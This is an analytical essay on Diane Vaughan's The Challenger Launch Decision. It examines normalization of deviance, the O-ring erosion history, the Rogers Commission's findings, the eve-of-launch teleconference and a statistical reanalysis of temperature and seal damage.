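# Diane Vaughan's The Challenger Launch Decision and the Normalization of Deviance

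## What was Vaughan trying to explain, and why did she reject the official account?

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan about why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, although engineers had advised against it the night before. The shuttle broke apart, and all seven people aboard died. A presidential commission led by William Rogers called the decision flawed, and much of the press believed NASA's managers had knowingly risked lives to keep a schedule. Vaughan argued that the launch was a mistake the managers made while following NASA's rules.

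Vaughan called what went wrong in the years before the launch the normalization of deviance. In this process, a group repeatedly reinterprets departures from expected performance as acceptable, until they count as normal. The departures she meant were technical (damage to rubber seals), not breaches of rules. She traced the process to three causes. The first, which she called the production of culture, was that engineers and managers built up, decision by decision, a shared belief that the damage was an acceptable risk. The second, the culture of production, was that budget politics, schedules and engineering norms made it seem ordinary to trade safety against cost and time. The third, structural secrecy, was that hierarchy, specialization and reporting procedures hid how serious the problem was without anyone needing to conceal it.

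### The accident

Two solid rocket boosters, each a stack of steel cases full of propellant, helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Where two cases met, a steel tongue on one fitted into a groove on the other, and two rubber-like O-rings ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push putty toward the primary O-ring, compressing the air between them and forcing the ring into the gap to seal it. The secondary ring was a backup. In a 1977 test with pressurized water, however, engineers found that the joint opened under pressure, an effect they called joint rotation, although their analysis had predicted that it would close.

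Cold made matters worse, because a cold ring springs back slowly and may not follow the metal as the gap widens. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F lost it for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. It was 36°F when Challenger lifted off, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers had recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, but their managers overruled them.

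Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986), the seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster. Hot gas escaped and struck the external fuel tank until the tank gave way.

NASA had a procedure for catching such dangers. Before each launch it held a Flight Readiness Review, which formally assessed engineering risk at four levels. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers handled Level III, and those responsible for the boosters worked at Marshall. The manager of the whole shuttle program, at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, handled Level II. The review ended about two weeks before launch with Level I, a conference led by NASA's associate administrator for space flight.

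### The official account

Many of the Rogers Commission's findings concerned poor communication between Level III and the levels above it. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had at first recommended against it. The Commission wrote that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and settle them internally. Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer." All of this happened under schedule pressure. NASA had projected 24 flights a year by 1990, but the Commission judged that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the agency and that it probably could not have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986.

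Together, these findings supply a motive, a warning, broken rules and silence toward superiors. They naturally suggest what Vaughan calls amoral calculation, in which managers knowingly weighed the danger against the schedule and broke rules in order to launch. The Rogers Commission did not go quite that far. It blamed the reporting system and wrote that Jesse Moore, the official in charge at Level I, "was not being intentionally deceived", although he was "obviously misled". Some journalists were less careful. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes "instant histories" in which they often treated the Commission's scenarios as quasi-crimes. Vaughan is therefore arguing partly against the Commission and partly against a harsher story that readers made out of its report, a distinction that matters when she charges the Commission with error.

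### A hypothesis in the trash can

Vaughan at first thought the Challenger launch was a case of organizational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she had published a theory of such misconduct in 1983. It held that competition and scarcity press organizations to break laws and rules, their structure and processes give them opportunities to do so, and regulators systematically fail to deter them. Together, these conditions encourage individuals to break rules for the organization's sake. By 1986 she was comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and she wanted to add a case of misconduct by a complex organization that did not exist to make a profit. NASA seemed ideal, and she planned a chapter on it.

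Vaughan's definition of misconduct required the violation of a rule. The first volume of the Commission's report mentioned violations on the eve of the launch, on two occasions in 1985, and earlier. She picked the three most controversial and checked them against NASA's procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that all three actions complied with the rules, so she discarded her hypothesis of misconduct and started over.

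Vaughan now asked whether conduct that looked deviant to outsiders after the accident had been ordinary to insiders at the time. To find out, she turned from the launch to reconstructing every decision on the boosters from 1977 to 1985. She also collected cases in which she thought the Commission had misread NASA's language or paperwork. Much of her argument rests on four of these cases, and readers can check each against what the Commission printed.

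### The disputed documents

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the charts that engineers had prepared for the boosters before each flight. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because when the shuttle flew with damaged seals and nothing happened, people concluded that the next flight was less risky than they had feared. Vaughan noticed that the Commission had looked only at charts for the boosters. Charts for other parts of the shuttle used the same words, and she found the reason by chance in the National Archives, in a safety document titled "The Acceptable Risk Process", written in March 1981, five weeks before the first shuttle flight. In it, NASA acknowledged that such an experimental machine would still carry some risk after engineers had done all they could, and that they had to decide before each launch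 whether the remaining risk was acceptable. To insiders, the words on a chart meant that the engineers had followed the safety procedure.

Vaughan is surely right about the vocabulary. But Feynman's complaint was about an inference, and engineers can follow a procedure for accepting risk even when their reasons are bad. The Rogers Commission provides better evidence against the roulette comparison. It recorded that before NASA accepted seal damage in 1984, Thiokol had estimated the deepest erosion it expected and tested a ring with slightly more material missing. The margin was arguably thin, but the decision rested on more than luck.

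The launch constraint is a harder case for Vaughan. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed and that hot gas had eroded the secondary. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then placed a launch constraint on later flights, and waived it for six launches in a row before Challenger. The Rogers Commission thought a constraint meant that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching, and that the waivers had compromised safety. Vaughan watched the hearings on video and saw commissioners grow angry as they asked why anyone would "waive" a constraint, by which they meant ignore it. She learned that a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that engineers had given the item an extra review and had justified an exception. A constraint was meant to force that review, and nobody at NASA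 took it as an order to stop flying.

The Rogers Commission's report contains support for this. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a problem remained a constraint until someone had resolved it or had "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight, so a constraint could be lifted by argument. Mulloy's argument was weaker than that. He told the Commission that he asked whether the damage stayed within past experience, which is a different question from whether it would recur. But the Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any Flight Readiness Review briefing, and neither Moore nor Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II, had heard of them. The Commission also cited paragraph 3.2d of NASA's problem-reporting document, which required project offices to inform Level II of launch constraints.

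This is less serious because Marshall did brief Level I on the damage itself in July 1985, and because the Rogers Commission conceded that NASA's reporting requirements were scattered across many documents, with little agreement about which applied. Mulloy did not hide the damage, and he had the authority to waive the constraint. But not telling Level II about the constraint looks like a breach of a written rule. Vaughan does not discuss that paragraph in her 2004 account, and her flat statement there that "rules were not violated" is too strong on this point.

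Her complaint about Leon Ray's memo is weaker. Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote in October 1977 about the joint that opened under pressure. Vaughan says the Commission reported that he had called the booster design unacceptable, when he had actually written that "no change" in the design was unacceptable and listed changes that would make it acceptable. He later joined a team that carried out those changes. But the Rogers Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes him correctly. It says that Ray characterized "no change" as "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign of the steel tongue as the best long-term option. The chapter opens by claiming that NASA's engineers had judged the design unacceptable, but the Commission had other grounds for that. In January 1979 Ray drafted a memo, signed by his superior John Miller, that called Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the joint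 "completely unacceptable". Vaughan is still right that engineers responded to the early protests, which a reader who sees only the protests will miss. NASA fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims (thin metal strips that tighten the joint), though it did not make the redesign that Ray preferred.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, sent a memo to his company's vice president for engineering on July 31, 1985. He warned that if a joint between two booster cases failed as the nozzle joint had, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of human life. The Commission printed the memo as one of the internal warnings that NASA and Thiokol had failed to heed. Vaughan replies that "catastrophe" was a term from NASA's system for ranking the effects of failure. That system put over 700 of the shuttle's 60,000 component parts in the same category as the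 boosters, and she argues that Boisjoly was only stating the known consequence of a failure in that category. People who wanted to convey real worry spoke of having "a long day" or "a bad day".

Other memos support her point about the word "catastrophic", which Boisjoly's own vice president and Miller also used in routine correspondence. But the warning in Boisjoly's memo does not depend on that word. He called the survival of the joint in such a case "a jump ball", and he closed with language that no ranking system supplied, writing of "my honest and very real fear" that without immediate action the company stood to lose a flight. The vice president announced a task force on the seals three weeks later, so he at least seems to have read the memo as more than a formality.

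### The archive and its limits

Vaughan could dispute the presidential commission's account in such detail because she had access to its evidence. The Commission had demanded every NASA document on the boosters and later deposited the collection, over 122,000 pages, in the National Archives. Government investigators had also conducted 160 interviews for the Commission, which filled about 9,000 transcript pages, and nearly 60 percent of the people they questioned never testified in public. Vaughan also used some 2,500 pages of hearing testimony, the records of a congressional inquiry, and the risk assessments for every shuttle launch, which she obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. She conducted her own interviews as well, but gives no count because there were so many and she repeated them so often. She waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers, when she knew enough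 to ask what the Commission had not. The first conversations lasted four to eight hours each.

Vaughan calls her method historical ethnography, which means reconstructing a past group's culture and reasoning from the documents it left. Ethnographers usually watch people at work, but Vaughan could only read what they had written. She first sorted the interviews by topic, as she had in earlier research, but stopped because this took statements out of sequence. Instead she went through the decisions in chronological order, worked out who had taken part in each, and compared what each person said after the accident with what the documents showed that person doing before it.

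The Commission did not have time to do this. President Reagan had given it a few months, and its members searched the documents by key word and relied on investigators' briefings. Knowing the outcome, the investigators looked for people who could explain bad decisions. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch. The Commission called the seven who had opposed launching to testify, and none of those in favor. This seriously biased the testimony from which so many readers formed their picture of honest engineers and reckless managers.

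The archive can show what people signed, whom they told, and whether they treated the seals like other parts, but it reveals less about their motives. Compliance with the rules is not evidence of either bad or good faith, since a manager can follow the rules and still be coldly calculating. The archive also omits doubts that nobody wrote down, and the people interviewed knew that seven astronauts had died and that others blamed them for it. Vaughan warns that researchers must ask what went unrecorded, and cites her own work as an example. She had rejected the idea that a macho, risk-taking culture drove the launches, reasoning that NASA often delayed them. She later conceded that women were almost absent from the archive and that she had not sought out NASA's female staff, who might have told her more.

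She also sent her draft to the people she had interviewed. Their corrections were mostly minor and factual, and only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The managers' agreement proves little, because the book cleared them of misconduct. Stronger evidence about belief comes from the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. They had no schedule to protect, yet they had prepared the earlier charts that classed the seals as an acceptable risk. Ruthless management also doesn't explain why even Boisjoly, despite the fear in his memo, told the Rogers Commission that bench tests of the first fraction of a second after ignition had been "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances".

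## How did damaged seals come to count as an acceptable risk?

Vaughan uses the production of culture to explain how engineers and managers came to accept damage to the seals, the culture of production to explain why they kept accepting it, and structural secrecy to explain why nobody else stopped them. She holds that none of these three causes was sufficient alone, and that together they produced the normalization of deviance.

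The deviance was in how a seal behaved, and only outsiders called it deviance, after the accident. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article for wildland firefighters, that the engineers at first took such behavior as a signal of danger, then considered it and reclassified it as acceptable.

### The five steps

In Vaughan's reconstruction, the decisions followed five steps. Engineers found a signal of possible danger, someone officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and NASA launched.

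The Rogers Commission's chapter on the booster joint, *An Accident Rooted in History*, reproduces enough documents to trace one anomaly from start to finish. After the flight of February 3, 1984, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten into the rubber of two primary O-rings, damage known as erosion. One ring came from a nozzle joint and the other from a field joint, which workers assembled at the launch site by stacking one case on another. The charred patch on the field joint's ring was about an inch long and up to 0.050 inches deep. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the damage in its tracking system.

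In the review that followed, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, objected on February 29 that Thiokol had not yet supplied data on how well an eroded ring would seal. Coates added that Leon Ray disputed Thiokol's figures for how far the joint opened, and he called Thiokol's plans for resolving the problem "very weak". On March 8 Marshall nevertheless recorded that the erosion did not constrain future launches. On March 30 Level I approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", and the shuttle flew on April 6. It came back with another eroded ring in a nozzle joint and signs of heat on a ring in a field joint.

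According to Vaughan, the first decision to accept a risk set a numerical standard, and a successful mission then turned that standard into a precedent. For example, in February 1985, after a flight with much worse seal damage, Marshall justified the next launch to Level I with a single chart that referred back to the March 1984 review.

### From the first test to the last summer

Engineers began accepting problems with the joint before the shuttle first flew. In the 1977 test, the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, though Thiokol had expected it to close. Thiokol's engineers doubted this would cause significant trouble and scheduled no further tests to find out. In February 1979, Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Officials at one of them told him the gap was larger than any they had experience with, and their first thought was that NASA should consider a different type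 of seal.

In November 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its total failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. The engineers who wrote the entry contradicted this rating in the same document. They noted that once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum, the joint opened enough for the backup, a secondary ring, to lose its compression, and that nobody knew whether the ring would then seal.

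Erosion first appeared in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Hot gas had eroded one of the rings by 0.053 inches, though neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. No field joint on any booster recovered later had deeper erosion in its primary ring. Vaughan considers the acceptance of this damage the critical decision, because the people who accepted it had expected no damage. One manager told her "you can't go back" after accepting the first anomaly, and compared it to losing one's virginity.

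But Vaughan's five steps fit this case badly. Thiokol did investigate the cause in 1982, and suspected holes in the putty meant to shield the rings. However, the Rogers Commission found that no level of the Flight Readiness Review for the next mission considered the erosion, and that Marshall did not give it a tracking number, although it gave them to other anomalies. NASA therefore seems to have accepted the erosion partly by omission, which reflects worse on the agency than the process Vaughan describes, and all the other acceptances rested on this one.

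Further tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring no longer worked once the joint had opened. On December 17 they changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1, which meant that it had no reliable backup, and listed the effect of a failure as the loss of mission, vehicle and crew. Because NASA's rules required a backup, headquarters had to sign a waiver, which it did in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

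The new rating hardly changed how people reasoned about the joint. Glynn Lunney, who ran the program at Level II when the waiver went through, told the Commission he had assumed both seals would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Mulloy thought much the same. Staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept writing "1R" in documents about the erosion long after the change. This mattered a great deal because the case for tolerating damage to the primary ring relied on the secondary ring.

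Meanwhile NASA was making the damage more frequent. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the two rings. The putty could hold that air in and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition jets of hot gas went through them and struck the ring. In the first nine flights, inspectors found one damaged ring in a field joint. Once the test pressure there reached 200 pounds, more than half of the missions had such damage. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent as the pressure increased.

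The tradeoff was defensible. Engineers preferred to be certain that the rings were in position, even if that meant some erosion, which they thought they could bound. The tradeoff also gave them a familiar explanation whenever they found damage.

On January 24, 1985, NASA launched a shuttle with the seals at 53°F, the coldest yet. Gas got past the primary rings of two field joints, which engineers call blow-by, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly recalled that the grease between the rings had turned black "just like coal". Blow-by worried him more than a jet striking a ring that had already sealed, because a ring erodes much faster when gas flows around it before it has closed the gap. He described a race between the sealing and the erosion. In February, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next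 flight could behave the same way, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable."

On the April 1985 flight, the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Gas eroded that ring to a depth of 0.171 inches and the secondary ring to 0.032 inches. Thiokol had predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion, and a newer model had lowered that limit to 0.070. Mulloy told the Commission that the 0.090 figure applied only to a ring that had sealed. Marshall blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure, raised the pressure, and kept flying by waiving the launch constraint. The Commission found that the Level I briefing that July did not mention that the erosion had far exceeded the prediction. Commissioner Robert Hotz suggested to Mulloy that NASA's criteria for flight had gone up as its experience of erosion increased. Mulloy agreed, but he took the question to be about the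 ring that never sealed.

Eight years before Vaughan's book, Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, described a similar process, which they called fine-tuning. Repeated success and gradual acclimatization change people's beliefs about the odds of future success, and they keep adjusting the system in ways that lower its actual odds until a serious failure occurs. Starbuck and Milliken traced this process to engineers and managers who pursued partly inconsistent goals while trying to learn from experience. Vaughan had also expected to find the two groups in conflict. She found instead that they had made the decisions on the seals together, so she had to explain why people with such different jobs agreed.

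### Why compromise seemed normal

Part of the reason, Vaughan argues, was how engineers are trained. A NASA manager told her, "We are all engineers by training". Drawing on sociological studies of the profession, she says engineers learn to expect tight budgets, deadlines and orders from above. They look for a design that is good enough at the price and see the conflict between cost and safety as part of the job, so they don't feel that they have betrayed anything when they accept a compromise.

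By then, NASA had become the kind of workplace that such training prepares people for. Vaughan writes that Congress had given the agency a blank check during the Apollo program. Support for space exploration later shrank, and NASA narrowly won approval for the shuttle, by promising that it would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites on a regular schedule. The White House and Congress cut the agency's budgets, and keeping to the schedule became the way to secure the next year's money. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", as if the testing were over. The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter to schedule pressure, but in *System Effects* Vaughan faults it for treating the pressure as the creation of NASA's own leaders.

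The Commission's evidence on the choice of contractor supports her here, and it does not rely on interviews given after the accident. In 1973 NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and verification. NASA chose Thiokol anyway, because its costs were lowest and officials thought it could easily correct the technical weaknesses.

By the 1980s cost also influenced which problems got attention. The manager of the booster project told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." Vaughan reads the remark as that of someone who did not believe the rings could destroy the shuttle and therefore ranked them by what they cost. Her reading is more plausible than treating the remark as a confession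 of amoral calculation.

NASA's older engineering culture, which had served Apollo well, also made matters worse. It demanded quantitative evidence for any recommendation about a launch and left no place for intuition. Engineers could justify a flight with a number showing that the joint would hold, but they could not delay one because of a bad feeling, even to run the tests that might have produced numbers to support it. The booster project's chief engineer told Vaughan that a redesign cost money and time, so anyone who wanted one had to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly."

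This is probably the most persuasive part of her account of the culture of production, because it doesn't depend on NASA always having put the schedule ahead of safety, which it plainly did not do. For example, NASA halted flights to repair a cracked fuel duct that everyone could see was dangerous. The problems it put behind the schedule were the ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

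### Why nobody intervened

NASA had safety offices, an outside safety panel and the four levels of the Flight Readiness Review, but none of them stopped the flights. Vaughan explains this partly by how the evidence arrived, piece by piece and in a pattern that made each piece look harmless.

Some signals of danger were mixed, because engineers would find damage, trace it to something like a bit of lint on a ring, and correct it, and then several flights would show no damage. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. The damage of January 1985 followed three nights at around 20°F in Florida, and Boisjoly told investigators that there had been "no scramble to get temperature data" because nobody expected such cold again. By the middle of 1985, nearly every flight had erosion, so the signal had become routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that they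 understood the joint.

Vaughan goes too far when she writes that the engineers had no evidence in 1985 that temperature was responsible. Thiokol told Marshall in February 1985 that cold made blow-by more likely, and its bench tests that spring showed cold rings failing to return to shape. The signal was weak mostly because the engineers guessed that such severe cold was unlikely to recur.

Her remaining category is the missing signal, which never reached anyone who could have acted on it. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. Vaughan found that by the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. After the January 1985 flight, Mulloy asked for a full history of the erosion, and Thiokol produced an 18-page analysis that included a warning about temperature. The Level I briefing later in February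 reduced this to one chart, without the warning. This could happen without anyone concealing anything, because briefings for senior officials are meant to leave out detail.

A clerical mistake was enough to keep the launch constraint out of the reviews for Challenger. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell of Thiokol, who was still working on a repair for the joint, wrote to request this. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff marked the erosion problem closed on January 23, 1986, so nobody raised the constraint as an open item.

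NASA's safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge an engineer's assessment. They relied on the program they oversaw for money, authority and information, and they lost people to budget cuts even as the flight rate rose. An outside safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already thought it serious.

But a meeting on August 19, 1985 does not fit this account well. Managers from Thiokol and Marshall went to NASA headquarters and presented every known case of erosion. They warned that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to continue flying if the joints passed certain checks. The Rogers Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Vaughan can reply that everyone at NASA knew about the damage,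 but that the organization's structure obscured how serious it was. That is a fair reply, but headquarters accepted the conclusion because the engineers themselves believed it, so in this instance structural secrecy added little to what the production of culture had already done.

### Russian roulette

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman called it a clue that something was wrong when the rings eroded at all, because nobody had designed them to. He thought it scandalous that engineers believed the damage was acceptable. Officials had treated the erosion as evidence of a safety margin. Gas had eaten through a third of a ring's radius, and a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under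 the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

He also examined the mathematical model behind the predictions. The model assumed that erosion depth varied as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. Engineers had picked the exponent because it best fit data on a similar material, and had no physical reason for it. Some of the data points were twice the fitted value and others were half of it. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on the holes that had formed in the putty.

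Vaughan answers that engineering analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced the engineers it was safe to fly, so no one was playing Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, agreed, reasoning that a person playing roulette knows death may be imminent and that NASA's people had not seen the risk that way. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, so this is not an independent endorsement. But the Board was harsher about the analysis than her reply suggests, calling the engineering work "incomplete and inadequate" and concluding that engineers had understood what was happening to the seals but never why. It compared their experience base to "an elastic waistband" because they kept expanding it to include larger deviations.

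"Never why" is a little unfair, because Thiokol did have an explanation for the erosion. It attributed the damage to a jet of gas passing through a hole in the putty, and the record of the leak checks supports this. But Thiokol could not predict how strong a jet would be or when a ring would fail to seal. In January 1984, two weeks before the flight whose damage prompted the 0.090-inch standard, NASA associate administrator James Abrahamson wrote to Marshall that the agency was flying motors whose basic design and test results were not well understood.

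The standard left little room for error. The worst erosion that Thiokol thought possible was only about 5 percent below the cut that it cited as safe. The argument for flying a lighter booster casing in 1983 had cited a test that implied a wider margin, in which a ring with 0.125 inches missing sealed at the same pressure. But an error of the size Feynman described, a factor of two, would exceed even that margin, unless Thiokol's calculation, which it called conservative, had already allowed for it. The standard also covered only rings that had sealed. The blow-by of January 1985 was a warning that a ring might not seal, and the nozzle ring from that April never sealed.

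Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy during questioning that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should at least have suspected it for the field joint. Mulloy answered that the weak leak check had let a faulty ring through at the nozzle, and that field joints already got the stronger check. The stronger check would catch a ring that was faulty before launch, but not a sound ring that the cold had made too slow to follow the opening joint.

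Vaughan correctly describes what the engineers believed, but Feynman is right that they had poor support for it. Their accounts are closer than the dispute over his Russian roulette comparison suggests. Vaughan herself says the success of earlier missions helped convince the engineers, and Feynman objected to treating that success as evidence of safety.

Feynman found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had limited the running time of certain turbine blades to 1,375 seconds, the point at which inspectors had found cracks. Aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA officials came to argue that a blade failed only if it broke, so they treated cracks as a maintenance issue. Vaughan saw "acceptable risk" as the language of an ordinary procedure. If Feynman was right about the engines, that procedure could weaken a safety standard there too.

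## Was the decision to launch a mistake or misconduct?

For years Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers had agreed that the damaged seals were an acceptable risk. On the evening of January 27, 1986, they disagreed, and the managers prevailed. The suspicion of misconduct rests mostly on that evening, so Vaughan's claim that the launch was a mistake depends on what people said and did then.

### The teleconference

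NASA was the first to raise the question of the cold. High winds had postponed the launch to the next morning, and forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties. At about 1 p.m. a Marshall manager asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the cold. The question went to Utah, where Robert Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the motors, called the engineers together. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, told Ebeling to prepare charts and make sure engineers, not program managers, made the decision.

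At the first teleconference, at 5:45, Marshall's Judson Lovingood understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to involve Level II.

The main teleconference began at 8:45. The Rogers Commission lists 34 participants, 14 at Thiokol's plant in Utah, 15 at Marshall and five at Kennedy. Roger Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rings, so that sealing the joint would be like shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring moved too slowly, the joint might open too far for the secondary ring to seal. Someone asked him to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring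 temperature on any earlier shuttle flight.

NASA's side attacked the evidence. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy, the booster manager, said the data did not change the reasoning that had justified flying the shuttle. He also objected to a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and by his own account may have said that it could keep NASA from launching until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, asked for five minutes to confer in private.

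The caucus lasted half an hour. Arnold Thompson, who had run the bench tests on cold rings, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease from January 1985. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the secondary ring was in position to seal the joint if the primary failed. The second argument depended on gas getting past the primary ring early, before the joint had opened, and the engineers feared that cold would delay this.

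When the line reopened at about 11, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, McDonald had been arguing against the launch while the line was muted, and had told NASA's managers he would not want to defend it before a board of inquiry. But he had spoken only once on the open line, just before the caucus, when he asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring could seal. Hardy took this as support for launching.

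At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to say that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. They did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the matter was settled. Lucas was outside the chain of approval and passed nothing on, so the objection never reached Level II or Level I.

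### Conformity or departure?

Vaughan concludes that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster." NASA's engineers expected arguments to be backed by numbers, and Boisjoly had too few. People also deferred to rank. One engineer told investigators he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but said, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." Even Boisjoly testified that managers had the right to hear an engineer out and then decide. Managers at Level III also did not pass problems they considered settled to higher levels.

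The distance between sites made this worse. Vaughan found that participants knew only what happened at their own site and what they heard on the teleconference, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol brought them together afterward to compare accounts. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

Vaughan also complains that, among working engineers, the Commission heard only from those who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room in Utah had said anything in favor of launching. But he could speak for only one of the three sites, and he acknowledged that some people had since said they supported the decision.

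The burden of proof is a more serious problem for Vaughan. Boisjoly and Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night had to show that they were not. If so, Marshall's managers departed from one of NASA's most important norms. But Hardy considered the questioning typical of such reviews, and Brian Russell of Thiokol said it felt very much like a Flight Readiness Review.

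However, something similar happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because of ice on the pad. Its vice president of engineering told investigators he had said "we cannot prove it is safe". NASA normally asked contractors for that proof, but it launched anyway, and the Rogers Commission concluded that the agency appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove the launch unsafe. Vaughan could reply that the O-rings were already officially an acceptable risk, so anyone who wanted to change that needed new evidence. This reasonably describes how the managers thought, but it doesn't cover the ice, which was new to everyone.

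### The numbers nobody had

The full flight record would have strengthened the engineers' case. The Rogers Commission later compared O-ring temperature with damage to the field joints on all 24 earlier flights. Damage occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

If temperature made no difference and damage fell at random on seven of the 24 flights, the chance that the four coldest would all have damage would be about 1 in 300. Of the C(24,4) = 10,626 ways to choose four flights, only C(7,4) = 35 include only damaged ones. Tufte (1997), in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, notes that the boosters from one of the warm flights were lost at sea, so nobody knows the condition of their rings. Without that flight, the chance is about 1 in 250.

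These figures exaggerate the strength of the evidence because they use a cut-off chosen after the damage was known. A rank-sum test, which ranks the flights by temperature and needs no cut-off, gives a chance of roughly 1 in 50 that seven flights picked at random would be as cold overall as the seven damaged ones. Another possible cause of the damage was the higher leak-check pressure, which blew holes in the putty. NASA was using it by the time of all four cold flights, which came after the first nine missions. But even among the 15 later flights, six of which had damage by Tufte's count, the chance that all four cold ones would be damaged is only about 1 in 90 if temperature had no effect.

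This was a good reason to wait for a warmer day, especially as even the upper end of the forecast, 29°F, was 24 degrees colder than any previous shuttle launch. But it doesn't prove that a ring would fail at that temperature.

Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blames the people who drew Thiokol's charts. The 13 charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights, which had launched at 53°F and 75°F. Gas had got past the rings on both, so the comparison seemed to show that temperature didn't matter. Tufte thinks a simple plot of damage against temperature for every flight would have exposed the danger. Textbooks often reprint a plot of only the seven damaged flights, which shows no pattern, as if the participants in the teleconference had studied it. Tufte points out that two members of the Commission's staff drew that plot after the accident, and that the participants discussed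 less data than it shows.

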